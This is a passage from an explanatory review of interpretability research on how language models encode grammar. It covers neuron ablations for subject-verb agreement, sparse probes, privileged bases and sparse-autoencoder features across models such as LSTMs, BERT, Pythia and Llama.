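Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, avoided changing individual neurons because doing so often affects unrelated properties. They used a second network to break the activations of Llama-3-8B into more specific features, then changed one feature at a time while the model translated sentences. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation and rarely affected the other attributes they checked. As with the shifts in BERT, they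 usually had to push a feature beyond its normal range, and sometimes the output became nonsense. They also found that some features with a large effect on a probe had much less effect on the model's output.

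## Can switching off a few neurons damage a grammatical ability?

Yes, but the damage is usually partial. In one recurrent network, setting a single neuron to zero made subject-verb agreement fail in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy". In seven transformers with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, zeroing the 1 percent of neurons that responded most to a grammatical phenomenon usually lowered accuracy on it by only a few points.

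### Two number neurons in a recurrent network

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that stores information in memory cells as it reads a sentence. The network had 1,300 neurons in two layers. They zeroed each neuron in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

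Zeroing two of the neurons had a much larger effect than zeroing any other. Without neuron 776, accuracy on plural subjects followed by a singular noun, as in "the boys near the car greet", fell from 92.0 to 48.0 percent, which is no better than guessing. Zeroing neuron 988 cut accuracy on singular subjects followed by a plural noun, as in "the boy near the cars greets", from 87.2 to 54.2 percent. When the verb came directly after the subject, no single neuron made much difference.

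The way an LSTM updates its memory explains how one neuron can do this. At each word, the content of a memory cell becomes

*C<sub>t</sub>* = *f<sub>t</sub>* *C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *i<sub>t</sub>* *C̃<sub>t</sub>*

where *C̃<sub>t</sub>* is the new information, and the gates *f<sub>t</sub>* and *i<sub>t</sub>* range from 0 to 1. To carry the number of "boys" to the verb, the cell has to store it at "boys" (*i* near 1, *f* near 0) and then hold it past "car" (*i* near 0, *f* near 1). The gates of both neurons roughly followed this pattern.

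Lakretz and colleagues also found ten other neurons that tracked whether the most recent noun was singular or plural. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on the easy sentences more than zeroing random sets of neurons did. These neurons don't help when another noun comes between the subject and the verb, so the network had no good substitute for neurons 776 and 988 in the harder sentences.

Zeroing neurons one at a time can miss groups that act together, and zero may not be the value that switches a neuron off. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) therefore trained a search to find a set of neurons and the values to give them. One penalty kept the set small, and another discouraged changes to the network's other predictions. In the same LSTM, replacing the values of five neurons at the subject reversed the preferred verb form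 in 88.8 percent of cases. Replacing about three neurons' values at every word reversed it in 99.3 percent.

In the every-word version, the search chose neuron 776 in all 25 runs and neuron 988 in 44 percent of them. It also chose neurons 79 and 498, which the one-by-one test had not picked out, in every run. As with the shifts in multilingual BERT, the result shows that these neurons can control the verb's number, but not that the network fails without them.

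### Agreement neurons in BERT and GPT-2

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, looked for similar neurons in transformers, including BERT, multilingual BERT, GPT-2 and the multilingual model XGLM. They gave each neuron the value it would have if the subject had the opposite number. In "The doctor near the cars ___ it", for example, a neuron received its value from "The doctors near the cars ___ it". They then measured the change in

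*y* = P(wrong verb form) / P(correct verb form)

If "observe" is initially half as probable as "observes", *y* is 0.5. If replacing one neuron raises *y* to 0.6, the neuron's effect is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.2.

Mueller and colleagues ranked all neurons by this effect and replaced more and more of the top ones together. In simple English sentences, where the verb directly follows the subject, the combined effect peaked when they had replaced 5.8 percent of the neurons in BERT, 8.7 percent in multilingual BERT, 16.5 percent in XGLM and 25 percent in GPT-2. Beyond these peaks, adding neurons reduced the effect because many of the remaining ones weakly favour the wrong form, so the peaks should not be read as minimal sets.

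In multilingual BERT, the top neurons together raised *y* more than three-hundredfold, but replacing every neuron at once barely changed it. A model can therefore contain neurons that respond strongly to agreement and still show only a weak preference for the correct verb.

For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The farmers that the parent loves confuse", almost every batch of neurons added to the effect in XGLM. Mueller and colleagues conclude that long-range agreement involves most of this model's neurons. The LSTM had the opposite pattern, with single neurons for long distances and a larger group for short ones. This may be because an LSTM has to hold the subject's number in memory while it reads the words in between, whereas a transformer's attention can retrieve it directly from the subject.

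The agreement neurons did more than track common word combinations. Many of the top 30 neurons for each English sentence structure were also in the top 30 for other structures, but almost none were in the top 30 for frequent word pairs such as "police officer" or for plausible descriptions such as "red apple".

### Zeroing one percent of a larger model

Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested a much wider range of grammar than agreement, using BLiMP, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues used for their grammaticality probes. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 minimal pairs (pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point). Each set covers one phenomenon, and the sets fall into 12 categories such as subject-verb agreement, ellipsis and quantifiers. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the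 use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) counts BLiMP among the most widely used benchmarks of this kind. It treats the scores as a sign of syntactic ability, as most users do, but acknowledges that this is debated.

For each phenomenon, the researchers used half of the pairs to choose neurons. They recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of each sentence, dropped the plus or minus sign, and compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using Welch's t-test:

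*t* = (*m<sub>g</sub>* − *m<sub>u</sub>*) / √(*s<sub>g</sub>*²/*n* + *s<sub>u</sub>*²/*n*)

Here *m<sub>g</sub>* and *m<sub>u</sub>* are the average sizes of the activation on the two kinds of sentence, *s<sub>g</sub>* and *s<sub>u</sub>* are the standard deviations, and *n* is the number of sentences of each kind. A neuron scores high if the difference is large and consistent. The top 1 percent is 675 to 1,310 neurons, depending on the model.

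The neurons selected from one half of the data largely matched those selected from the other half, with an overlap of 63 to 95 percent depending on the phenomenon. When the researchers randomly relabelled half of the grammatical sentences as ungrammatical, the overlap was 1.03 percent, about what chance would produce.

They then zeroed the selected neurons and tested the model on the other half of the pairs. They repeated this with larger and smaller sets of neurons, and with the neurons set to an average value instead of zero. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost on average.

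| Neurons changed | Selected neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |

Switching off 0.5 or 1 percent of the neurons clearly does more damage when they are the selected ones than when they are random. At 5 percent, most of the loss is probably general damage, since switching off random neurons does almost as much damage.

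The last row is a weaker check than it appears, because in five of the seven models it nearly repeats the test in the second row. The replacement value was a single average over all neurons in all layers, not each neuron's own average, and in those five models it is almost zero. The larger loss from random neurons therefore probably comes from the other two models, GPT2-XL and Gemma.

Losses also varied widely around the average of 7.61 points. Gemma-3-4B lost 20.91 points and Mistral 7B lost 12.72, while the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model lost only 0.76. The other four models lost between 3.92 and 5.54. Without Gemma and Mistral, the average would be 3.93 points. Size can't explain these differences, because the DeepSeek and Mistral models are almost equally large.

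The models also did not lose more accuracy on phenomena for which the choice of neurons was more stable. A neuron can evidently respond reliably to a phenomenon without contributing much to the model's preference for the grammatical sentence.

### Three kinds of agreement share neurons

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also compared the top 1 percent of neurons across all 2,211 pairs of phenomena. The highest overlap was 86.05 percent, and some pairs shared few neurons or none. No neuron in any model was in the top sets for all 67 phenomena, but one in Gemma was in the top sets for 52.

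The clearest groups were determiner-noun agreement ("these cats"), subject-verb agreement ("the cat sleeps") and anaphor agreement ("the girl saw herself"). The table shows the average overlap between the neuron sets for these kinds of agreement and other neuron sets.

| Compared with | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Other phenomena of the same kind of agreement | 23.10 to 68.91% |
| Other kinds of agreement | 15.26 to 23.17% |
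| Word substitutions that leave the grammar intact | 13.33% |
| Phenomena other than agreement | 5.72 to 8.23% |

Quantifiers and irregular forms did not form such groups. Each phenomenon in these categories had a stable set of neurons, but phenomena in the same category shared very few. The models don't seem to use a common set of neurons for everything linguists group under either category.

As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another word of similar length and frequency, then selected neurons that distinguished the original sentences from the altered ones. They conclude from the lower overlap with these neurons that the agreement neurons primarily capture syntax. However, the 13.33 percent overlap is close to the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement, and higher than the overlap with other grammatical phenomena. Some of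 the shared neurons may therefore respond to unexpected words in general.

It is also unknown whether the shared neurons matter for every kind of agreement, because the zeroing test measured accuracy only on the phenomenon used to select the neurons. Researchers could test this by zeroing the neurons selected for determiner-noun agreement and checking whether accuracy falls more on subject-verb agreement than on, say, ellipsis.

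Another measure from 2025, the Syntactic Sensitivity Index, is less suited to finding shared neurons. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe it as measuring how strongly a neuron distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences for one phenomenon relative to others, so a neuron that responds equally to all three kinds of agreement would score lower than one that responds to only one. Switching off high-scoring neurons made grammatical sentences less predictable for the model, which is further evidence that neurons selected by contrasting sentences can affect its output.

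### Agreement neurons across languages

Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated the comparison in Russian and Chinese, using Gemma. Different kinds of agreement shared neurons in these languages too, although the overlap was not distinctive for some categories. The agreement neurons for Russian and English overlapped by 9.99 percent on average, and those for Chinese and English by 2.22 percent. Chance would give about 1 percent, so Chinese and English share few agreement neurons. Agreement works differently in Chinese, where a noun's meaning determines which classifier goes with it.

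For subject-verb agreement in 90 languages, the overlap in neurons between two languages ranged from none for some pairs, such as Tamil and Breton, to 71.84 percent for Serbo-Croatian and Czech. Among the 57 languages with complete grammatical descriptions, pairs with more similar grammar tended to share more neurons. But languages with similar grammar often have similar vocabulary too, as Serbo-Croatian and Czech do, and the comparison doesn't separate the two.

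Results from earlier models were mixed. Mueller and colleagues found that languages in XGLM shared more agreement neurons than chance would explain, even for different sentence structures, but languages in multilingual BERT rarely shared them. Most agreement neurons in both models were specific to one language.

### Hidden units with negative inputs

In *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects on one grammar test when they changed hidden units inside the feed-forward blocks. A hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, then passes it through a fixed function. An older function, ReLU, turns every negative value into zero. Many newer models use SiLU, which turns *x* into *x* / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). An input of −1 becomes about −0.27, so negative values can still carry information.

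In each layer, the researchers picked the 1 percent of units whose pre-activations differed most from a bell-shaped distribution, without using grammar to choose them. They then set only the negative pre-activations of these units to zero. One control changed a random 1 percent of units in the same way. The other changed the 20 to 50 percent of units with the most bell-shaped distributions, enough to worsen the model's predictions of ordinary text as much as the original change did.

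They tested grammar with BLiMP and with Targeted Syntactic Evaluation (TSE), a set of about 350,000 minimal pairs. TSE covers subject-verb agreement, reflexives such as "herself", and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | Test | Unchanged | Selected 1% | Random 1% | Larger control set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
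| | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 84.1 | 85.9 |
| Mistral 7B | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 83.2 | 82.8 |
| | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 84.5 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 82.4 | 81.3 |
| | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 84.7 | 82.4 |

Llama and Mistral dropped almost to chance on TSE, but the same change lowered their BLiMP scores by only 3.7 and 5.4 points. BLiMP averages over many phenomena, and in Llama the damage was greatest for ellipsis and subject-verb agreement. The measured loss of grammatical ability therefore depends heavily on which constructions the test includes.

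Kong and colleagues also used eight tests of reasoning and reading comprehension to check whether the damage was specific to grammar. In Llama, switching off the selected units lowered scores by about 4 points on average, compared with 11 for the larger control set. The contrast was even clearer in Mistral. In Qwen, however, switching off the selected units did slightly more damage than switching off the control set on these tests too, with average losses of about 2.0 and 1.7 points. The evidence for specialised grammar units is therefore good in Llama and Mistral but weak in Qwen.

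The most important units in Llama were in the early layers. Changing only those in the first four layers raised the error rate on words such as "ever" by 20 points. Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks and found the neurons for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement mostly in the final layers. The results are compatible, because early units can supply information that agreement depends on, while later ones respond to whether the agreement is correct.

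### Eighteen hidden units in Pythia

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest set of neurons in these transformer studies. It traces how Pythia-1b, a model with 1 billion parameters, carries the grammatical number of "key" to the verb in sentences beginning "The key to the cabinet". The final circuit has one attention head and 18 of the model's 131,072 hidden units. Ten of the units act at the subject, and the head moves the number information to the last word before the verb, where the other eight influence the choice between "is" and "are".

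They selected most of the candidate units by estimating how much each one affects this choice, and measured the result with the agreement gap:

*G* = average of log [P(correct verb form) / P(wrong verb form)]

In the intact model, the gap was 3.48, which makes the correct verb form about 32 times as probable as the wrong one on a typical sentence. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages reduced the gap to 0.76, a drop of 78 percent, so Yao and colleagues call the circuit 78 percent necessary. Replacing them with activations from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number changed the gap to −2.29, meaning the model usually preferred the wrong verb form.

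With the circuit's activations set to their average, the correct form was still about twice as probable as the wrong one. The attention head also accounts for much of the effect, because averaging it alone reduced the gap by 67 percent. The result is strong evidence for a narrow route through the model, but the 18 hidden units account for only part of the effect.

Pythia-1b had learned agreement after about 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the set of hidden units behind it kept changing and generally shrank, though unevenly. The number of subject units needed for half of the effect was 42 after 8,000 steps, 21 after 18,000 and 41 after 50,000. A count from one finished model may therefore depend partly on when its training stopped.

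Some of the 18 units seem to work against the correct verb form, like the many opposing neurons in multilingual BERT. Interventions might therefore improve a model's grammar as well as damage it. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) report gains on grammaticality benchmarks after manipulating the syntactic components they identified.

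### How much of the ability survives?

In the 2025 agreement study, most of the grammatical ability remains after the neurons are switched off. Mistral 7B scores about 83 percent on BLiMP, so a loss of 12.72 points would leave it at about 70 percent. Since guessing scores 50 percent, the model would keep about three fifths of its advantage over guessing. A model with a similar starting score and the average loss of 7.61 points would keep about three quarters.

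One explanation is that syntax is distributed or redundant, so the other 99 percent of the neurons can maintain most of the accuracy. But the t-test may also have missed the neurons that matter most. The Pythia results make this a serious possibility, because a much smaller set chosen for its influence on the verb had a large effect. The comparison is not exact, since the Pythia researchers studied only one kind of agreement and included an attention head. Still, the accuracy that remains after zeroing one set of neurons is only an upper limit on the accuracy that would remain after zeroing the most damaging set of the same size.

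The size of that set probably also differs between constructions. In the LSTM, zeroing neuron 776 did little harm when the verb directly followed a plural subject, but a great deal when a singular noun came between them. A model can lose an important neuron and still score well on a test of mostly easy sentences.

### Why a contrast and a probe can select different neurons

A probe for grammatical number and a contrast between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences look for different information. Suppose that one neuron represents the subject's number and another represents whether the subject and verb match, with these values at the end of the sentence:

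| Sentence | Number neuron | Match neuron |
|---|---|---|
| The cat sleeps | −1 | 1 |
| The cats sleep | 1 | 1 |
| The cat sleep | −1 | 0 |
| The cats sleeps | 1 | 0 |

A probe can label the subject as singular or plural perfectly from the number neuron. But that neuron's average is the same for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, so a contrast between them does not pick it out. The contrast picks out the match neuron, which is useless for the number probe because it has the same value on "The cat sleeps" and "The cats sleep". A probe trained to judge grammaticality, like those of Wang and colleagues, would also pick the match neuron.

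The model may nevertheless depend on the number neuron rather than the match neuron. A left-to-right model computes the probability of "sleeps" from the words before it, including "cat". The match neuron can take its value only after the verb has appeared, which is too late to affect that probability. Kryvosheieva and colleagues selected neurons by their activations at the last token, so their sets may contain many neurons that respond to an error without helping to prevent it. Zeroing such a neuron would lower accuracy only if it also contributed to predictions earlier in the sentence.

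The t-test also compares only the sizes of activations, without their signs. A neuron with a value of 2 on every grammatical sentence and −2 on every ungrammatical one separates them perfectly, but it scores zero because both values have the same size. A linear probe would easily use this neuron. But the t-test scores each neuron separately, so correlated neurons don't lower each other's rank as they can in a probe.

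Probing can identify neurons that affect agreement. Lakretz and colleagues trained a linear probe on an LSTM to predict each word's depth in the sentence's syntactic structure. In most tests with a noun between the subject and verb, zeroing the neurons with unusually large probe weights reduced agreement accuracy more than zeroing random sets of neurons. One of these neurons, 1150, stayed active from the subject to the verb and had exceptionally strong connections to the gates of neurons 776 and 988. These connections kept the subject's grammatical number stored in those two neurons until the verb.

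## Does the answer depend on counting single neurons?

The answer depends largely on counting single neurons. A property can lie along one direction in a layer's activations and still take many neurons to predict, because a direction can run across any number of neurons. In *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations*, Hernandez and Andreas (2021) could predict parts of speech in BERT from 4 to 10 well-chosen directions, but they needed more than half of a layer's neurons when they used single neurons instead. In larger models, researchers have traced grammatical number to a handful of directions. It is less clear whether a few directions are also enough for the syntactic properties that needed the most neurons.

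### One direction, four neurons

Suppose that only one of four neurons distinguishes plural nouns from singular ones. All four have independent noise with the same standard deviation, and this neuron's average activation is *d* standard deviations higher on plural nouns. A probe can use this neuron alone, because the other three add no information.

If we rotate the space so that the difference points equally along all four axes, each neuron's average differs by *d*/2, because the direction (½, ½, ½, ½) has length 1. The noise in each neuron stays the same. A probe that adds up *k* of the neurons gets a separation of √*k* × *d*/2, which is *d* again when it uses all four. The table shows the accuracy for *d* = 4, assuming bell-shaped noise and equal numbers of singular and plural nouns.

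| Neurons used | Accuracy before rotation | Separation after rotation | Accuracy after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 2.00 | 84.1% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 2.83 | 92.1% |
| 3 | 97.7% | 3.46 | 95.8% |
| 4 | 97.7% | 4.00 | 97.7% |

With a half-point margin, the rotation increases the minimal neuron set from one neuron to four without destroying any information. If the same difference were spread evenly across all 768 neurons of a BERT layer, the minimal set would contain about 700.

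With a stronger signal, such as *d* = 20 across 768 neurons, any 100 of them would separate the nouns by about 7 units, and a probe would make almost no mistakes. Random neuron sets in BERT may therefore do well partly because one strong signal is spread across many neurons, not because the model holds many separate copies of it.

### Layer outputs and hidden units

Rotation matters most for layer outputs, which most of the neuron counts use. The attention and feed-forward steps of a transformer read from and add to a running sum called the residual stream. They read it by multiplying it by weight matrices. If someone rotated every vector *x* in the stream with a matrix *R* and adjusted each weight matrix *W* to match, the model would compute the same result:

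(*W R*<sup>T</sup>)(*R x*) = *W x*

(The normalisation steps would also need adjusting.) In theory, BERT's 768 neurons per layer are one of infinitely many possible sets of axes, and there is no reason to expect linguistic properties to line up with them.

The choice of axes matters for the hidden units inside a feed-forward block, because a non-linear function acts on each unit separately. ReLU, for example, turns (3, −2) into (3, 0), but rotating the vector 45 degrees clockwise, applying ReLU and rotating it back gives (0.5, 0.5). Researchers call such axes a privileged basis. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) studied only hidden units for this reason.

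Trained models don't fully match the theory. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates of the residual stream behave differently from random directions. They ruled out layer normalisation and the limited precision of computer arithmetic as causes, and tentatively attribute the difference to Adam, a common training algorithm that scales its updates separately for each coordinate. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* supports this explanation, since the effect disappeared in models trained with plain stochastic gradient descent.

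BERT's developers also trained it with Adam, so its neurons may not be entirely arbitrary axes. But a few neurons with unusually large values could produce a privileged basis even if no grammatical property aligned with a single neuron. One could test this directly by rotating BERT's activations at random, ranking the new coordinates, and checking whether the minimal sets grow.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They looked for the parts of the model's feed-forward blocks that support subject-verb agreement. They kept the most important parts active, set the rest to their average values, and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb form survived. They needed about 100 times fewer parts when the parts were hidden units than when they were individual numbers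 in the blocks' outputs. Only a linear step turns the hidden units into the outputs, so the difference comes largely from the choice of axes.

With a better method for estimating importance, about 200 hidden units (counting the same unit at two words as two) preserved nearly all of the feed-forward blocks' effect on agreement. The 18-unit circuit in Pythia-1b is even smaller, and Yao and colleagues found it nearly as effective as a set about 6,000 times as large. They don't consider it the complete mechanism, because another attention head and hidden units at the preposition also carry information about number.

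*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (2024) describes an English agreement circuit in which an attention head writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction of the residual stream. A hidden unit in the feed-forward block then reads that direction. Positive values of the unit make plural verbs more likely, and negative values singular ones. A probe on layer outputs could need many neurons to recover this signal, even though the model reads it as a single value.

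### Counting directions in BERT

Hernandez and Andreas measured the difference between directions and neurons more directly. Their probes reduce a layer's 768 numbers to a few weighted sums, then predict the label from those sums with a small non-linear network. For each task, they found the smallest number of sums that came within five points of the best accuracy. The table shows this number for BERT, with the accuracy in parentheses.

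| Layer | Parts of speech | Dependency labels | Finding the word's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4 (81%) | 6 (83%) | 13 (60%) |
| 1 | 5 (84%) | 6 (88%) | 17 (71%) |
| 4 | 6 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (77%) |
| 8 | 7 (88%) | 5 (90%) | 13 (81%) |
| 12 | 10 (85%) | 6 (88%) | 20 (76%) |

Random part-of-speech labels took between 26 and 256 directions, so the low numbers are not just a general property of the activations.

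Hernandez and Andreas started with a probe that used 10 directions and repeatedly zeroed the neuron whose removal did the least damage. They had to keep more than half of the neurons to stay within five points. This overstates the difference between neurons and directions because they did not retrain the probe, and they note that their step-by-step search could have missed smaller sets. Even so, 4 to 10 directions are far fewer than the 400 or so neurons that retrained probes needed for parts of speech.

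Dependency labels took about three times as many neurons as parts of speech in the BERT-era counts, but they take no more directions. Their greater spread may therefore come partly from counting neurons, though the comparison is loose because the five-point margin is generous. Finding which word another word depends on does take more directions, and Hernandez and Andreas conclude that BERT encodes relations between words less compactly than word categories.

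BERT also uses some of these directions. Hernandez and Andreas removed the three directions that distinguish kinds of verb from the last layer at the position of a masked verb. BERT became worse at choosing between singular and plural forms, but the total probability it gave to verbs fell only from 0.54 to 0.50. Removing four noun directions similarly impaired its choice of number for a masked noun but barely changed its choice of verb form. Lasri and colleagues had to remove many more directions to erase all information about number, whereas Hernandez and Andreas removed only one set of directions sufficient for each distinction.

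### More features than neurons

Many hidden units respond to several unrelated things. Rotation alone cannot explain this, and a more likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the text that the model represents as a direction. If the features were only rotated, the right set of axes would give each one its own axis, but this is impossible under superposition because there are more features than axes.

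Gurnee and colleagues show how such a code can work with five features placed at equal angles around a circle in a two-dimensional space. Reading a feature means taking the dot product of the activation with the feature's direction, subtracting a threshold, and setting negative results to zero. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447 and the threshold is 0.447, the reading for an active feature is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The reading for each of its two neighbours is 0.447 − 0.447 = 0, and the results for the other two are negative, so they are also set to 0.

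The code fails when several features are active at once. If features 1 and 3 are both active, the readout for feature 2 is 0.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 0.447, although feature 2 is absent. Superposition therefore suits features that rarely occur together. Specific word pairs are ideal, because the current word can complete only one of them.

Gurnee and colleagues found phrases that small groups of neurons appear to represent jointly in the early layers of the Pythia models. No single neuron reliably identified "social security" in ordinary text, because the neurons that responded to it also responded to many unrelated phrases. But adding the activations of three of these neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from all the other word combinations observed. All three responded to this phrase, but they differed in the other phrases they responded to.

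### Sparse probes in the Pythia models

Sparse probing tests how few hidden units are enough to recognise a feature. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use at most *k* hidden units from one layer, lowering *k* from 256 to 1. They tested over 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The linguistic features included 16 parts of speech, 29 dependency relations and 22 other grammatical features, such as past tense and plural number. Each probe made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a word is a verb.

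The table shows F1 scores averaged over all models and features, including non-linguistic ones such as programming languages, using the best layer for each feature. F1 combines the share of a probe's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and a perfect probe scores 1.

| How the units were chosen | 1 unit | 2 units | 4 units | 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
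| Difference between averages | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 |
| Weights of a probe with an L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 |
| At random | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 |

The first unit accounts for most of the performance, and the next seven add only 6 to 9 points. These numbers, like those from the yes-or-no grammaticality probes, can't be compared directly with the 400 neurons for parts of speech in BERT.

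Larger models needed fewer hidden units on average, but the trend came from features such as programming languages and facts about people. For parts of speech, the relation between accuracy and the number of units hardly changed with model size. The largest model has 524,288 hidden units, about 43 times as many as the smallest, so the same number of units is a far smaller percentage of its total.

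Larger models can also split a feature between several specialised units. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, one unit responded to passive verbs and neighbouring prepositions, and another to most verbs but not passive ones. A probe for "verb" may need both. In such cases, the property takes several units because the model's categories are narrower than the linguist's, not because of rotation or superposition.

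Suffixes and prefixes were among the few features that small sets of hidden units could not predict, although probes with many units did fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the token's embedding already contains this information, so dedicated hidden units would be redundant. A property can therefore be easy to find in layer outputs but spread across many hidden units, so the number of neurons that encode it in one place doesn't predict the number in the other.

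### Re-expressing activations as features

A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions without using any labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild an activation vector *x* from a large dictionary of directions:

*x* = *b* + Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *f<sub>i</sub>* *v<sub>i</sub>* + *ε*

Each *v<sub>i</sub>* is a direction, *f<sub>i</sub>* is how strongly that feature is active, *b* is a constant vector and *ε* is the part that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. The dictionary is often many times larger than the number of neurons, but training keeps most of the *f<sub>i</sub>* at zero for any one vector, so only a few dozen features may be active. In the example with four rotated neurons, the autoencoder could learn (½, ½, ½, ½) as one feature, which would reduce the count from four back to one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Towards Monosemanticity* to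 extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

To study grammar, Brinkmann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B. They also trained a probe for each grammatical concept in each of up to 23 languages, and estimated which autoencoder features most influenced its output. A small fraction of features had most of the influence, while many others had weaker effects. Up to half of the top 32 features for a concept were shared between languages. One feature was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender.

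To test whether the shared features matter, the researchers removed every feature that was in the top 32 for at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' average performance fell to 61 percent, close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter reduced it to 64 percent, so this small group accounts for most of the effect. But the researchers chose that quarter partly for how strongly its features influenced the probes, so the result doesn't show whether the drop came from sharing or strength. The test also measures what the probes rely on, not what the model does.

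Some features were shared between concepts. Pairs of grammatical values, such as "plural" and "past tense", shared 13.9 percent of their multilingual features on average, but "masculine" and "singular" shared 40.6 percent. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute this higher overlap to languages that mark both values in the same word, as French does with "il".

### Plural features in three models

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (November 2026) counted the features behind subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70m, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b. They used pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in the subject's number, such as "The man that the dog bites" and "The men that the dog bites". For each feature in the embedding layer, they replaced its value in one sentence with its value in the other and measured how far the model's preference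 for singular or plural verbs moved towards its preference in the other sentence. A score of 100 percent means changing this one feature had the same effect as changing the noun.

The table shows how many features moved the preference by more than 20 percent in at least one direction, and the scores of the strongest feature in each model. The ranges cover three sentence types.

| Model | Features | Strongest feature: plural to singular | Strongest feature: singular to plural |
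|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 7–8 | 63–74% | 19–26% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 1–3 | 47–110% | 25–37% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 2–3 | 33–88% | 67–96% |

Grammatical number is therefore compact in all three models, and more so in the larger two. Nearly all the features were active on plural nouns; only one, in Llama, was active on singular nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mostly mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. This would explain why removing a plural feature usually worked better than adding one in Pythia and Gemma, although Llama did not follow this pattern.

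Pythia's plural features also differed in meaning. One was strongest on words for people, such as "teachers" and "farmers", another on objects such as "lamps" and "cameras", and a third on words related to art, learning and religion. Several features here cover what a linguist would call one property, and each combines number with a kind of noun.

### How reliable are the features?

The number of features depends partly on how the autoencoder divides up the activations. For one type of sentence, the plural-to-singular scores of Pythia's eight features for grammatical number add up to about 360 percent, so the features cannot be separate shares of the signal. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their autoencoders split some features that belong together. The autoencoders for the larger models also had bigger dictionaries, so model size alone may not explain the drop in the number of features.

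An autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well even if its features aren't ones the model learned. Solinsky and Pakhomov's autoencoders explained 80 to 90 percent of the variance in most parts of Pythia-70m, but autoencoders for an untrained copy of the model explained about as much. In one attention head that carries grammatical number from the subject to the end of the sentence, removing a feature from the query vector (which helps determine where the head attends) at least halved the effect 11.04 percent of the time, compared with 11.62 percent for random directions.

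Changing a feature can also give a misleading impression of its normal role. Increasing one feature in Pythia-70m consistently made plural verbs much more likely. But in sentences where the verb should agree with the main subject, the feature's normal value followed the number of the other noun. The model was not using the feature for that agreement, even though changing it could control the verb.

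Finding a small circuit for subject-verb agreement may not require an autoencoder. Arora and colleagues found circuits of hidden units that were about as small and accurate as those made of autoencoder features. Much of the apparent gain from autoencoders may therefore come from comparing their features with layer outputs instead of with hidden units. Using hidden units also avoids the autoencoder's unexplained remainder *ε*, which can contain information the model uses.

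### Can separate features capture syntactic roles?

Grammatical number is relatively easy to represent as a separate feature because it has only two values in English. A word's role in a sentence is harder. If a model added up one direction for each word, "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor" would have the same vector. Giving every combination of word and role its own direction would solve this, but *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) points out that the number of combinations would be enormous.

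They propose that models combine a vector for the word, *f*, with a vector for its role, *r*, by multiplying every number in one by every number in the other. The sentence's representation is then the sum of these products:

*h* = *f*<sub>actor</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>subject</sub> + *f*<sub>see</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>verb</sub> + *f*<sub>chef</sub> ⊗ *r*<sub>object</sub>

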